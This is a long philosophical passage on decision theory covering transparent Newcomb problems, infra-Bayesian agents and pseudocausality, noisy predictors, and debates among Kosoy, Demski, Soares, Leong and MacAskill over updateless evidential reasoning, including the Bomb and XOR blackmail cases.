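In the transparent problem, the predictor may have foreseen any of the four policies. The next table shows what each policy earns under the full-box rule for each prediction. The agent contradicts the prediction only if its policy and the predicted one prescribe different actions for the contents it sees.

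| Agent's policy | Predictor foresaw 1/1 | Predictor foresaw 1/2 | Predictor foresaw 2/1 | Predictor foresaw 2/2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $0 |
| 1/2 | Contradiction | $0 | Contradiction | Contradiction | $0 |
| 2/1 | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2/2 | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 |

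The infra-Bayesian agent ranks 2/1 and 2/2 equally and above the others, but 1/1 and 2/1 actually earn the most. The ranking is wrong because the agent can't expose some false predictions. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a 2/1 agent will follow 2/2, the agent finds B empty and takes both boxes, as a 2/2 agent would. It would have taken only B if B had been full, but it never sees a full box, so its behavior never contradicts the prediction.

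Gelb concludes that the agent comes to expect an empty box whatever its policy, and that either choice on seeing B full can be optimal under its hypothesis. This expectation describes the worst case and can be too pessimistic. If the agent happened to settle on 2/1, the real predictor would fill B every time and the agent would collect $1,000,000. But under the agent's hypothesis, 2/1 is no better than 2/2, and 1/1, which would also earn $1,000,000, is worse than both.

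Under the empty-box rule, the same method works.

| Agent's policy | Predictor foresaw 1/1 | Predictor foresaw 1/2 | Predictor foresaw 2/1 | Predictor foresaw 2/2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | Contradiction | $1,001,000 | Contradiction | Contradiction | $1,001,000 |
| 2/1 | $1,000,000 | Contradiction | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
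| 2/2 | Contradiction | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent correctly chooses 1/2. If the predictor wrongly expected the agent to take both boxes on seeing B empty, the agent would find B empty and take only B, contradicting the prediction. The agent can therefore rule out an empty B by being willing to leave the $1,000 if it sees that B is empty.

The worst-case rule alone doesn't explain the failure under the full-box rule. Diffractor's 2020 technical work also allows hypotheses in which the environment depends directly on the agent's policy. An agent that starts with the right hypothesis of this kind chooses the same policy as updateless decision theory, even with a perfect predictor and the full-box rule. Diffractor called this analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes the agent already has the correct description of the problem. The analysis leaves open whether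 an agent could learn that description.

### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates the two rules is called pseudocausality. To define it, let C(π) be the set of complete histories in which every act is the one that π prescribes, whatever the observations. A decision problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* with the following property:

If every history that can occur under a policy π belongs to C(π*), then π is also optimal.

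In other words, every suboptimal policy differs from π* at some observation that it does not rule out. Otherwise, an agent following some suboptimal policy would always do what a π* agent would have done in its place, and yet earn less.

The full-box rule with a perfect predictor has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- For 1/1, the counterexample is 1/2. A 1/2 agent finds B empty and takes only B, as a 1/1 agent would, but gets nothing.
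- For 2/1, the counterexample is 2/2. A 2/2 agent finds B empty and takes both boxes, as a 2/1 agent would, but gets only $1,000.

Under the empty-box rule, 1/2 is the only optimal policy, and it passes. Every suboptimal agent visibly does something that a 1/2 agent would not do after the same observation. A 1/1 agent finds B full and takes one box, where a 1/2 agent would take both. 2/1 and 2/2 agents find B empty and take both boxes, where a 1/2 agent would take one.

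In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described the condition more loosely, as requiring that choices in a counterfactual with probability zero cannot affect what happens. Taken literally, this would exclude the empty-box rule as well, because a 1/2 agent gets its million for what it would do in front of an empty box it never sees. She added that such counterfactuals may affect the agent in one direction. The formal definition captures this asymmetry because it depends only on what the suboptimal policy rules out, so the optimal policy may rule out any observation.

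Diffractor explains the same asymmetry by what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent can deal with a perfect predictor if it has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it, as when it leaves $1,000 beside an empty box. The method fails if the agent has to make a good situation worse to bring it about, as when it leaves $1,000 beside a full box, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of the situation in which it could prove the prediction false.

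Gelb states a theorem about repeated play. If a problem is pseudocausal, then as the agent gives more and more weight to later rounds, the lowest worst-case loss it can achieve approaches the lowest loss that any policy achieves in the real problem. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under its hypothesis therefore also does nearly as well as possible in the real problem.

The proof relies on repeated tests. Suppose the agent follows π* in every round. In a pseudocausal problem, a false prediction can make π* do worse than it really does only if there is some chance that the agent contradicts the prediction. Each harmful round therefore leaves at most a fraction *a* < 1 of the probability, so *m* harmful rounds leave at most *a*<sup>m</sup>. A few harmful rounds hardly change the average over a long series, and many harmful rounds leave almost no probability. The argument fails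 under the full-box rule with a perfect predictor because harmful false predictions can continue forever without losing any probability.

### When the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake

Gelb also considers a noisy predictor that follows the full-box rule, except that it fills B with probability ε for an agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full. It always fills B for an agent that would take one box. The loss in each round is the difference between $1,001,000, the most the agent could get, and what it gets.

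Suppose the predictor foresaw 2/2. With probability 1 − ε, B is empty, and an agent with either 2/1 or 2/2 takes both boxes and falls $1,000,000 short. With probability ε, B is full. A 2/2 agent then takes both boxes and loses nothing. A 2/1 agent would take only B, which contradicts the prediction, so this case is ruled out and also adds nothing to the loss. In a single round, the worst-case loss is therefore (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 for both policies, and the agent has no reason to prefer 2/1.

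Repetition separates them. If a 2/1 agent contradicts the prediction in any round, the whole history loses its probability. The only histories left after n rounds are those in which B was empty every time, and the average loss per round is

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> × $1,000,000.

This shrinks towards zero as n grows. A 2/2 agent never contradicts the prediction, so its average loss stays at (1 − ε) × $1,000,000 however long it plays.

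The supposed prediction may also vary from round to round. In a long series, a 2/1 agent does worst when the predictor expects a two-boxer in some rounds and a one-boxer in the rest, because the agent then meets fewer contradictions. The figures below are for ε = 1 per cent.

| Rounds | 2/2: worst-case average loss | 2/1: loss if predictor always foresaw 2/2 | 2/1: worst-case average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
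| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 2 | $990,000 | $980,100 | $980,100 |
| 100 | $990,000 | $366,000 | $366,000 |
| 1,000 | $990,000 | $43 | $36,900 |
| 10,000 | $990,000 | Almost $0 | $4,000 |

In the worst case for the series of 1,000 rounds, the predictor expects a two-boxer about 100 times. As the series gets longer, the last column approaches $1,000, which is the loss of an agent that gets $1,000,000 every time. Policy 2/1 already does better than 2/2 with two rounds, and Gelb finds that it is the best policy once there are enough rounds.

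This takes longer when the error rate is smaller. If ε is 1 per cent, the agent needs 69 rounds to halve the probability that the predictor always foresaw a two-boxer. If ε is one in a million, it needs about 693,000. With a perfect predictor, the probability never falls. By contrast, an agent that knows the rules and chooses a policy using its prior prefers 2/1 to 2/2 immediately, and its reason for doing so gets stronger as the predictor gets more accurate.

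The kind of error also matters. Suppose instead that the predictor sometimes leaves B empty for an agent that would take one box, but never fills it for an agent that would take both. A 2/2 agent then always finds B empty and takes both boxes, which is also what a 2/1 agent does when B is empty. The problem is still not pseudocausal, and no amount of repetition helps. The learner can show that it would take one box only if the predictor occasionally fills B for an agent it expects to take both.

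### Should anyone expect a learner to succeed?

In the discussion with Leong, Kosoy said she was leaning towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed on problems that aren't pseudocausal. To succeed, an agent would have to keep following the optimal policy after an observation that its assumptions entirely exclude, which she called being "too updateless". She argued that a learner can't do this, though it may sound reasonable for a single, fully described problem. When a learner observes something that is impossible under one hypothesis, it has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others.

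A learner that has found B empty in every round might suppose that the predictor always expects it to take both boxes, or that nobody ever fills B. Both hypotheses rule out a full box, so if the learner saw one, it would drop them and decide using the hypotheses that remained. It has no reason to base what it would do with a full box on a hypothesis that rules one out.

The argument does not count equally against leaving $1,000 beside an empty box under the empty-box rule, even though a 1/2 agent never sees an empty box there either. An agent that finds B empty can keep its hypothesis until it acts, because the predictor may have expected it to take both boxes. The observation is impossible only in combination with taking one box, so the agent's plan to take one box rules it out.

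Garrabrant described a tension between Bayesian updating and reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent, roughly, if it never wants to replace its own way of making decisions. Garrabrant thought this important enough to give up updating for it. Kosoy would partly give up updating, but where a problem isn't pseudocausal, she would give up reflective consistency so that the agent can still learn.

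Kosoy therefore treats pseudocausality as part of what makes a decision problem fair. A fairness condition is necessary because anyone can invent a problem that rewards a particular kind of agent. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could pay a million dollars only to agents of that kind, but that wouldn't show that other agents were irrational. Defenders of CDT have made a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky rejected that complaint. Kosoy's condition counts Newcomb's problem as fair. It excludes the full-box rule if the predictor never fills B for an agent that would take both boxes, and a perfect predictor never does. In a footnote, she left room for a fairness condition that admits more problems than pseudocausality does but fewer than updateless decision theory would.

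Leong replied that learning agents should be held to a higher standard and should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that there is probably an impossibility theorem here, but she didn't state or prove one.

A simple method suggests that any such theorem would need careful assumptions. An agent could follow each of the four policies for 100 rounds and keep the one that paid best. If a perfect predictor using the full-box rule always forecast the policy being tried, 1/1 and 2/1 would tie for best. The agent would learn that one-boxing when it sees a full box pays, because it records its whole policy with each payment, including the part it didn't use. But it would learn nothing about whether to prefer 1/1 or 2/1.

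Kosoy mentions trial and error over whole policies in a footnote, as an easy way to get a learning algorithm if one doesn't care how fast it learns. She thinks it misses the point, which is for the agent to exploit regularities in its environment. The complaint is fair, since the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. But it concerns efficiency, whereas she meant her argument about refuted hypotheses to show that a learner can't succeed at all. Her positive results also leave practical work to do. She describes infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for algorithms to meet, and when she wrote, nobody had proposed an algorithm with good guarantees for the class of problems that includes the coin toss.

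### A correction and two games with buttons

Kosoy later qualified her argument after her spouse pointed out that she had misdescribed another of her theories, infra-Bayesian physicalism. In this theory, published in 2021, the agent's hypotheses describe a physical world that includes the agent and the computations it carries out. Pseudocausality is not quite the right test of fairness for such an agent. Kosoy said the agent would take one box in a simple repeated version of the full-box problem, even with a perfect predictor. She gave two more complicated examples where it might still depart from updateless decision theory.

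In one game, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent would take one box both after pressing A and after pressing B. The agent is not allowed to randomize. An updateless agent takes one box after either button and gets $1,000,000. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard the version of itself that presses B as "not really me". It then sees no reason to think anyone could predict what this other agent would do, and it may take both boxes.

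Experience alone would not easily correct it. An agent that presses A and takes one box may find that box empty because it would have taken both boxes after pressing B. Up to that point, its actions are the same as a successful agent's.

In the other game, a light is either green or red, and the agent presses one of two buttons before playing Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box if, for at least one of the buttons, the agent would take one box after seeing a green light and pressing that button. In fact the light is always red. An updateless agent plans to take one box after green and both after red, so with the usual amounts it gets $1,001,000. A physicalist agent may plan to take both boxes whatever the colour. If it remembered seeing a green light, it would conclude that it had to revise all its assumptions about the world, including the assumption that one-boxing would be rewarded.

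Under the empty-box rule, a 1/2 agent never sees an empty box, but an agent with another policy would. No policy makes the light turn green, however, so agents that always take both boxes behave the same in every round as agents that take one box only after green. One of these groups still earns $1,000,000 more than the other.

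## Do these cases show that updateless evidential reasoning is incoherent?

Someone who calls updateless evidential reasoning incoherent may mean that it leaves some options without a value, that it commits the agent to contradictory beliefs, or that it produces plans the agent won't carry out. A theory can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a person who resolves every morning to skip dessert and eats it every evening has an unstable plan, but their beliefs need not be contradictory. Critics also complain that an updateless agent gives up a guaranteed $1,000 because of probabilities it no longer holds. This objection is more about irrationality than incoherence, but it is harder to answer.

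### Options without a value

The objection about missing values is fair against EDT applied to single acts after the agent has looked. Once a perfect predictor has filled B, this version of EDT can't value taking both boxes, so it can't compare that option with taking only B. The updateless version conditions on the policy alone, so policy 2/2 has an ordinary value of $1,000. It still can't value a policy with prior probability zero, which makes the theory incomplete but doesn't make the agent's probabilities inconsistent.

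### Supposing what the agent has already excluded

The charge of contradictory beliefs is that an agent that sees a full box has to consider taking both boxes, even though it can deduce from the predictor's perfection that it won't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so comparing taking one box with taking both seems worthless.

The contradiction arises only if the agent keeps its observation while supposing the other act. An updateless agent sets the observation aside and supposes that it has policy 2/2, finds B empty and takes both boxes. These suppositions are consistent, and the agent can use them to compare policies without believing them.

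Leong, who proposed erasing information to get a real choice, thinks the question of what to do is trivial before the erasure, because only one act is consistent with what the agent knows. Soares takes nearly the opposite view in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has developed several theories of this kind.) A full enough description of a deterministic agent and its world rules out every act but one, so if reasoning about impossible acts were a mistake, no such agent could deliberate at all. Soares thinks an agent decides by making bad outcomes contradictory. For example, when a program compares several acts and returns the best one, it makes returning a worse one impossible.

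Soares applies this to predictors, who have to consider situations that may turn out to be impossible. His summary is that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient".

The correspondent suspected that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent, so it doesn't matter what a theory recommends in them. One example is Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo and waits in that city. A CDT agent that expects to stay would rather flee, and one that expects to flee would rather stay, so it can't both predict its own choice correctly and make the best response to that prediction. Soares replied that this is true only if "best response" is defined as in CDT, which lets the agent imagine escaping. If the agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, the best response is to stay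 and save the cost of the journey. Updateless EDT also recommends staying, since Death finds the agent under either policy.

Soares also argues that whether a problem is consistent can depend on which agent faces it. In a version of the cosmic-ray case, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its normal choice, and it would then need a hospital visit costing $1,000. The agent is certain that it will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits it. An EDT agent expects to lose $900 overall if it takes the $100, so it takes the $1 and the description comes true. A CDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the description was false. Soares counts this in CDT's favour, since nobody can put a CDT agent into that bad situation.

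Updateless EDT doesn't clearly avoid this problem. Ignoring observations doesn't help, because the agent observes nothing before choosing. If "policy" just means the act the agent ends up performing, updateless EDT also takes the $1. If it means what the agent would do when undamaged, the description of the case makes the agent certain that its policy is to take the $1. The policy of taking the $100 then has probability zero, so the theory again assigns it no value.

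### A dinner the guest should refuse

Leong doubts that an agent can literally make its situation inconsistent, because any situation it is in must be consistent. Leong also sees no rule for deciding which impossible acts count as options. If the agent may consider taking both boxes when it certainly won't, it is unclear why it may not also consider turning into a bird.

Demski answered that a decision algorithm comes with a list of possible outputs and considers everything on the list. He also defended the literal reading with the "chicken rule", which requires an algorithm to take a different act if it ever proves that it will take a certain one. The algorithm would do this if it found such a proof, but it never finds one, provided that its methods of proof are sound. The rule also prevents a practical problem. Suppose an agent that reasons by proof must choose between $5 and $10. If it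 could prove that it will take the $5, it could also prove anything about what would follow from taking the $10, including that it would end up with nothing.

Demski's best example against treating the question as trivial is the dinner case, in which the predictor serves only dishes that it foresees the guest will eat. Suppose the guest values a favourite dish at 10, pudding at 1 and going hungry at 0. Once the pudding has arrived, eating it is better than refusing it, and it is also the only act consistent with what the guest knows. But a guest who would refuse pudding and eat the favourite dish never gets pudding. (The predictor also needs a rule for guests who would refuse everything, and Demski suggests that it serve them nothing.)

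The empty-box rule has the same structure. With a perfect predictor, an agent that sees B empty can infer that it will take both boxes. If its policy were to do whatever its observation implies it will do, it would always find B empty and leave with $1,000. The best policy, 1/2, takes only B when B is empty, which is inconsistent with what that observation implies. Under the full-box rule, the best policies happen to prescribe the act that the observation implies, so consistency is easily mistaken for the reason to choose it.

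Leong doesn't advise the guest to eat the pudding, because erasing the right information would lead to the same policy that Demski recommends. They disagree about whether there is a real choice before the erasure. Demski imagines a theorist who is given a world with a gap in it and must design an agent to fill it. Leong wants a standard by which an outside observer, given a complete description of the world and the agent, could judge whether the agent chose well. Neither approach implies that an updateless agent has contradictory beliefs.

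### Giving up a certain $1,000

The philosopher Will MacAskill's objection doesn't depend on contradictions. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. Applied to the full box, the argument is:

- The agent sees the million, so it is certain that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,001,000.
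- An agent that is certain of its payoffs should choose the highest.
- An updateless agent takes only B, because it uses probabilities from before it looked.
- An updateless agent therefore chooses irrationally.

In MacAskill's main example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She wrote in a note that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice sets no example and affects no later prediction. EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box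 and burning to death, which he considers worse than any of the strange advice EDT or CDT gives.

Updateless EDT can imply the same choice. If the predictor bases her decision on what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, a policy of taking the left box leads to death with probability 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, and one of taking the right box almost always costs $100. Taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than about $10<sup>26</sup> to avoid certain death.

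But MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, as a commenter on his critique pointed out. If it sees a left box without a bomb, the agent can have a policy of taking the left box when it is safe and the right box when the left contains a bomb. The predictor foresees that the agent would take a safe left box, so she leaves out the bomb. In the one case in a trillion trillion where she errs, the agent sees the bomb and pays $100 to take the right box instead of burning. Bomb is therefore an objection to updateless reasoning only if the predictor's rule resembles the empty-box rule, under which the agent must accept a bad outcome in a situation to avoid ending up in it.

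Demski compares an agent that takes the left box and finds itself burning to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. Losing doesn't show that the bet was bad. The comparison is fair to the policy, but the case is hard because the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box, while a gambler can't withdraw a bet after the dice have landed.

### Which of MacAskill's objections apply to the evidential version

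Guaranteed Payoffs and Bomb apply to any updateless theory, evidential or not. Most of MacAskill's other objections concern FDT's notion of running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country, and he thinks no further fact settles it. He also objects that if something gradually changed from a mere cause of one-boxing into a predictor of it, FDT would suddenly switch its advice at some arbitrary point. Updateless EDT needs only the probability of a full box given each policy, so it avoids both problems.

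*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 post, defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. Updateless EDT can't be defended this way because it doesn't use this kind of dependence, but a strong correlation between the agent and the predictor is enough for it.

Another of MacAskill's examples causes some trouble for updateless EDT, because the theory's advice depends on a prior that the problem doesn't specify. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. MacAskill argues that FDT would take both boxes, since the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm. Under updateless EDT, an agent whose prior includes the fact that it is Scottish should also take both, because its policy is no further evidence about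 the prediction. If the prior leaves out the agent's nationality, a policy of taking one box is evidence of being Scottish and so of a full box, which favors taking one box.

MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the prior at all. Suppose someone's prior favours avocado sandwiches over hummus, but they taste both and prefer hummus. He argues that judging by the prior would have them choose avocado. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what the agent has tasted. If the prior gives avocado a 60 per cent chance of being the favourite, and eating the favourite is worth 1 and the other sandwich 0, always choosing avocado is worth 0.6. Choosing whichever tastes better is worth 1 by the same prior. An updateless agent therefore uses its evidence. It chooses differently from an updating agent only when its response to an observation also affects, or is evidence about, what happens elsewhere.

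### The best act and the best policy

The two sides may be answering different questions. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, taking both boxes could be the best act even if it is best to be someone who takes one. MacAskill favours a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules alike by their expected utility. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when a cooperative character is the right one to have.

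He also doubts that any standard decision theory would be the best procedure. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be best to follow something else. And nobody has the time to calculate the expected utility of every act, so most people do better with simple habits.

A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, accepts a similar division but keeps the updateless recommendation in Bomb. It bases the recommendation on something like cooperation with one's past self, not on a theory of which act is best. This makes the recommendation less paradoxical but gives up the claim that decision theory alone supports it.

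Demski objects that the levels aren't independent, because CDT and EDT agents would often choose an updateless procedure for future problems, while an updateless agent would choose to stay updateless. MacAskill can accept this, since he already holds that the best procedure may recommend acts that aren't best. The objection is persuasive only to someone who thinks a theory of rational action should also recommend being an agent that follows it.

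### Putting an agent into a decision problem

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues more fully against separating the two questions. He distinguishes a decision point from a decision problem. A decision point consists of what an agent believes and values at a moment and the acts it can choose from. A decision problem is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. It can't read the procedure's source code, but it can call the procedure at several decision points, as the Haskell program for the full-box rule called the agent's function twice. "What should you do, given that B is full?" describes only a decision point. The story about the predictor explains how an agent could reach that point, and Demski thinks we need such a story before we can judge how well a procedure performs.

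He then asks whether the problem gives the procedure accurate beliefs, which he calls calibration. The smoking lesion fails this test for CDT. In that problem, smokers are much more likely to have the lesion. But CDT agents all smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking is not evidence of it among them. Putting a CDT agent in the problem therefore requires giving it a false belief about itself.

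Demski considers two versions of calibration. Roughly, observation calibration requires the agent's beliefs after an observation to match what happens in the worlds where that observation is true. Subjective-state calibration requires them to match what happens on all the occasions when the agent's decision procedure runs in that state of mind, including hypothetical ones. Suppose a perfect predictor imagines a 2/2 agent that is certain it sees a full box. The agent's belief fails subjective-state calibration because B is really empty, but it doesn't fail observation calibration because there is no world in which that agent sees B full. Subjective-state calibration therefore favours agents that update but know they might be imaginary, while observation calibration allows updateless ones.

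Demski thinks observation calibration is more general, since it allows predictors to imagine situations that never arise. If we accept it, and also judge procedures by their average payoff over the whole problem, one-boxing is better under the full-box rule. This conclusion depends mostly on the second condition. Demski has shown what follows from that standard, but an evidentialist who compares only agents with the same evidence will reject it. He also says he could come to think the two kinds of calibration are equally expressive.

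Demski's argument also leads him to think that we usually shouldn't criticize an agent for what it would do in a problem it can't face. Barnett allows this defence when the question is what to program into an AI, but not when it is what an ideally rational agent would do. David Lewis likewise wanted a theory that could advise people who are somewhat irrational, at least in what they know about themselves. Someone who wants such advice can reasonably ask what a committed one-boxer should do on finding an empty box, even if a perfect predictor would never let that happen.

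### Conflict within one agent

*Coherent Care* also argues from the nature of agents, whose parts and activities, such as a heart pumping blood or an animal searching for food, serve shared purposes. Demski infers that good advice shouldn't set one of an agent's decisions against another. He suggests testing that no change to the procedure would be better by the standards of some decision points and worse by those of none.

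This test is weaker than it may seem. Suppose that a noisy predictor follows the full-box rule and doesn't simulate anyone, and that the agent at each decision point cares only about its payoff there after updating on what it sees. If a 2/2 agent switched to 2/1, it would get $1,000 less in front of a full box and the same as before in front of an empty one. The switch isn't an improvement at every decision point, so policy 2/2 passes the test. It fails only if we assume that an agent in front of a full box also cares about the games in which it would have found B empty.

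Demski doesn't insist on that assumption. He sketches a view on which agents may be unsure what they value, and different observations may resolve that uncertainty differently. An agent that cares only about the world it finds itself in could then update fully without conflict. He says the details aren't settled.

He also concedes some drawbacks. Observation calibration requires an agent to give probability zero to acts it won't choose, and EDT can't value such acts. Applying the same requirement to policies would leave updateless EDT unable to value any policy but its own. An agent could avoid this by staying slightly uncertain about itself, but then its beliefs about itself would be slightly inaccurate. Demski thinks this problem reflects a real difficulty. An agent that learns from experience has little evidence about acts it rarely performs, so an unlucky prior could make it avoid a good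 act forever.

The other drawback is that an updateless agent needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't specify. An agent using EDT can work from its current beliefs, but an updateless agent must also choose which earlier beliefs to use, including how much mathematics they should contain. Updateless reasoning gives an optimal procedure for each suitable problem, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them.

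### Plans that change after the agent looks

The charge of unstable plans rests on the premise that a plan is defective if the agent can foresee having reason, by its own standards, to abandon it. An updateless agent that keeps the same prior and values will have no such reason, because after it looks, it makes the same comparison and gets the same answer. The charge does count against ordinary EDT, since an EDT agent that updates would pay to bind itself before it looks and pay to be released afterwards.

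The same reversal occurs in XOR blackmail, which MIRI's exchange also discusses. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and would not pay. ("XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two".)

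| Her policy | If she has termites | If she has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent. The expected loss is then $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing. Updateless EDT refuses, because the agent's policy affects who gets letters but is no evidence about termites. An EDT agent that updates on receiving the letter pays, because paying would show that it has no termites and refusing would show that it has them. Before any letter arrives, the same agent would have spent up to $990 to make itself unable to pay. Both acts have well-defined values even though the predictor is perfect, so the agent's change of mind can't be explained by conditioning on an event of probability zero.

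The correspondent concluded that refusing is the best strategy at the start and paying is the best given the letter. Soares disagreed, because paying has no effect on the termites. An evidentialist can answer that EDT doesn't imply that it does. But that answer doesn't explain why an agent should trust a later judgement that it would earlier have paid to prevent.

People may also find updateless plans hard to carry out because they lack willpower. Soares grants that someone in front of two full boxes may find the extra $1,000 too tempting, and compares this to someone who accepts a moral theory but lacks the will to live by it. He thinks he could take just one box, much as people keep New Year's resolutions by reasoning that if they give in today, they will probably give in tomorrow too. A person's lack of willpower doesn't make updateless reasoning inconsistent.

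An updateless agent could still abandon its plans if it changed its mind about which prior to use. For example, it might learn a mathematical fact, decide that its prior should have included that fact all along, and drop a plan that was best only while the fact was uncertain. Ignoring observations therefore keeps the agent's plans stable only if it also has a settled view of what counts as an observation.

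### What changes when the predictor can err

The missing value for taking both boxes and the apparent contradiction in front of a full box both require a perfect predictor, but the reversal in XOR blackmail does not. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether the agent would pay or refuse. After receiving the letter, an EDT agent expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing, so it still pays. Soares suggests that the problem could work even with a predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time, if termites cost enough compared with the payment. With these amounts and that predictor, EDT pays if the rumour of termites has a 50 per cent chance of being true but refuses if the chance is 1 per cent. Updateless EDT refuses however accurate the predictor is.

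Soares also argues that noise shouldn't change how we think about these problems. We can divide the games into those where the predictor is accurate and those where it errs, decide what is best in each, and combine the results. With the full-box rule and a 1 per cent error rate, policy 2/1 earns $999,000 more than 2/2 in the accurate games and $1,000,000 less in the others, for the average advantage of $979,010 calculated earlier. An EDT agent that updates on a full box can't combine the cases like this, because it concludes that the predictor was accurate if it takes one box and that the predictor erred if it takes both. Soares thinks this treats the predictor's accuracy as if it were under the agent's control. An evidentialist would say that the act is only evidence of the error, which is all that EDT requires.

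Noise strengthens MacAskill's objection to the updateless agent. If the predictor is perfect, the agent can say that it never gives up a guaranteed $1,000, because nobody who would take both boxes ever finds B full. It can't say this if the predictor is noisy, because a few 2/2 agents do find B full and take both boxes. Bomb depends entirely on error, because if the predictor were perfect and based her decision on what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, an agent that would take the left box would never find a bomb there.
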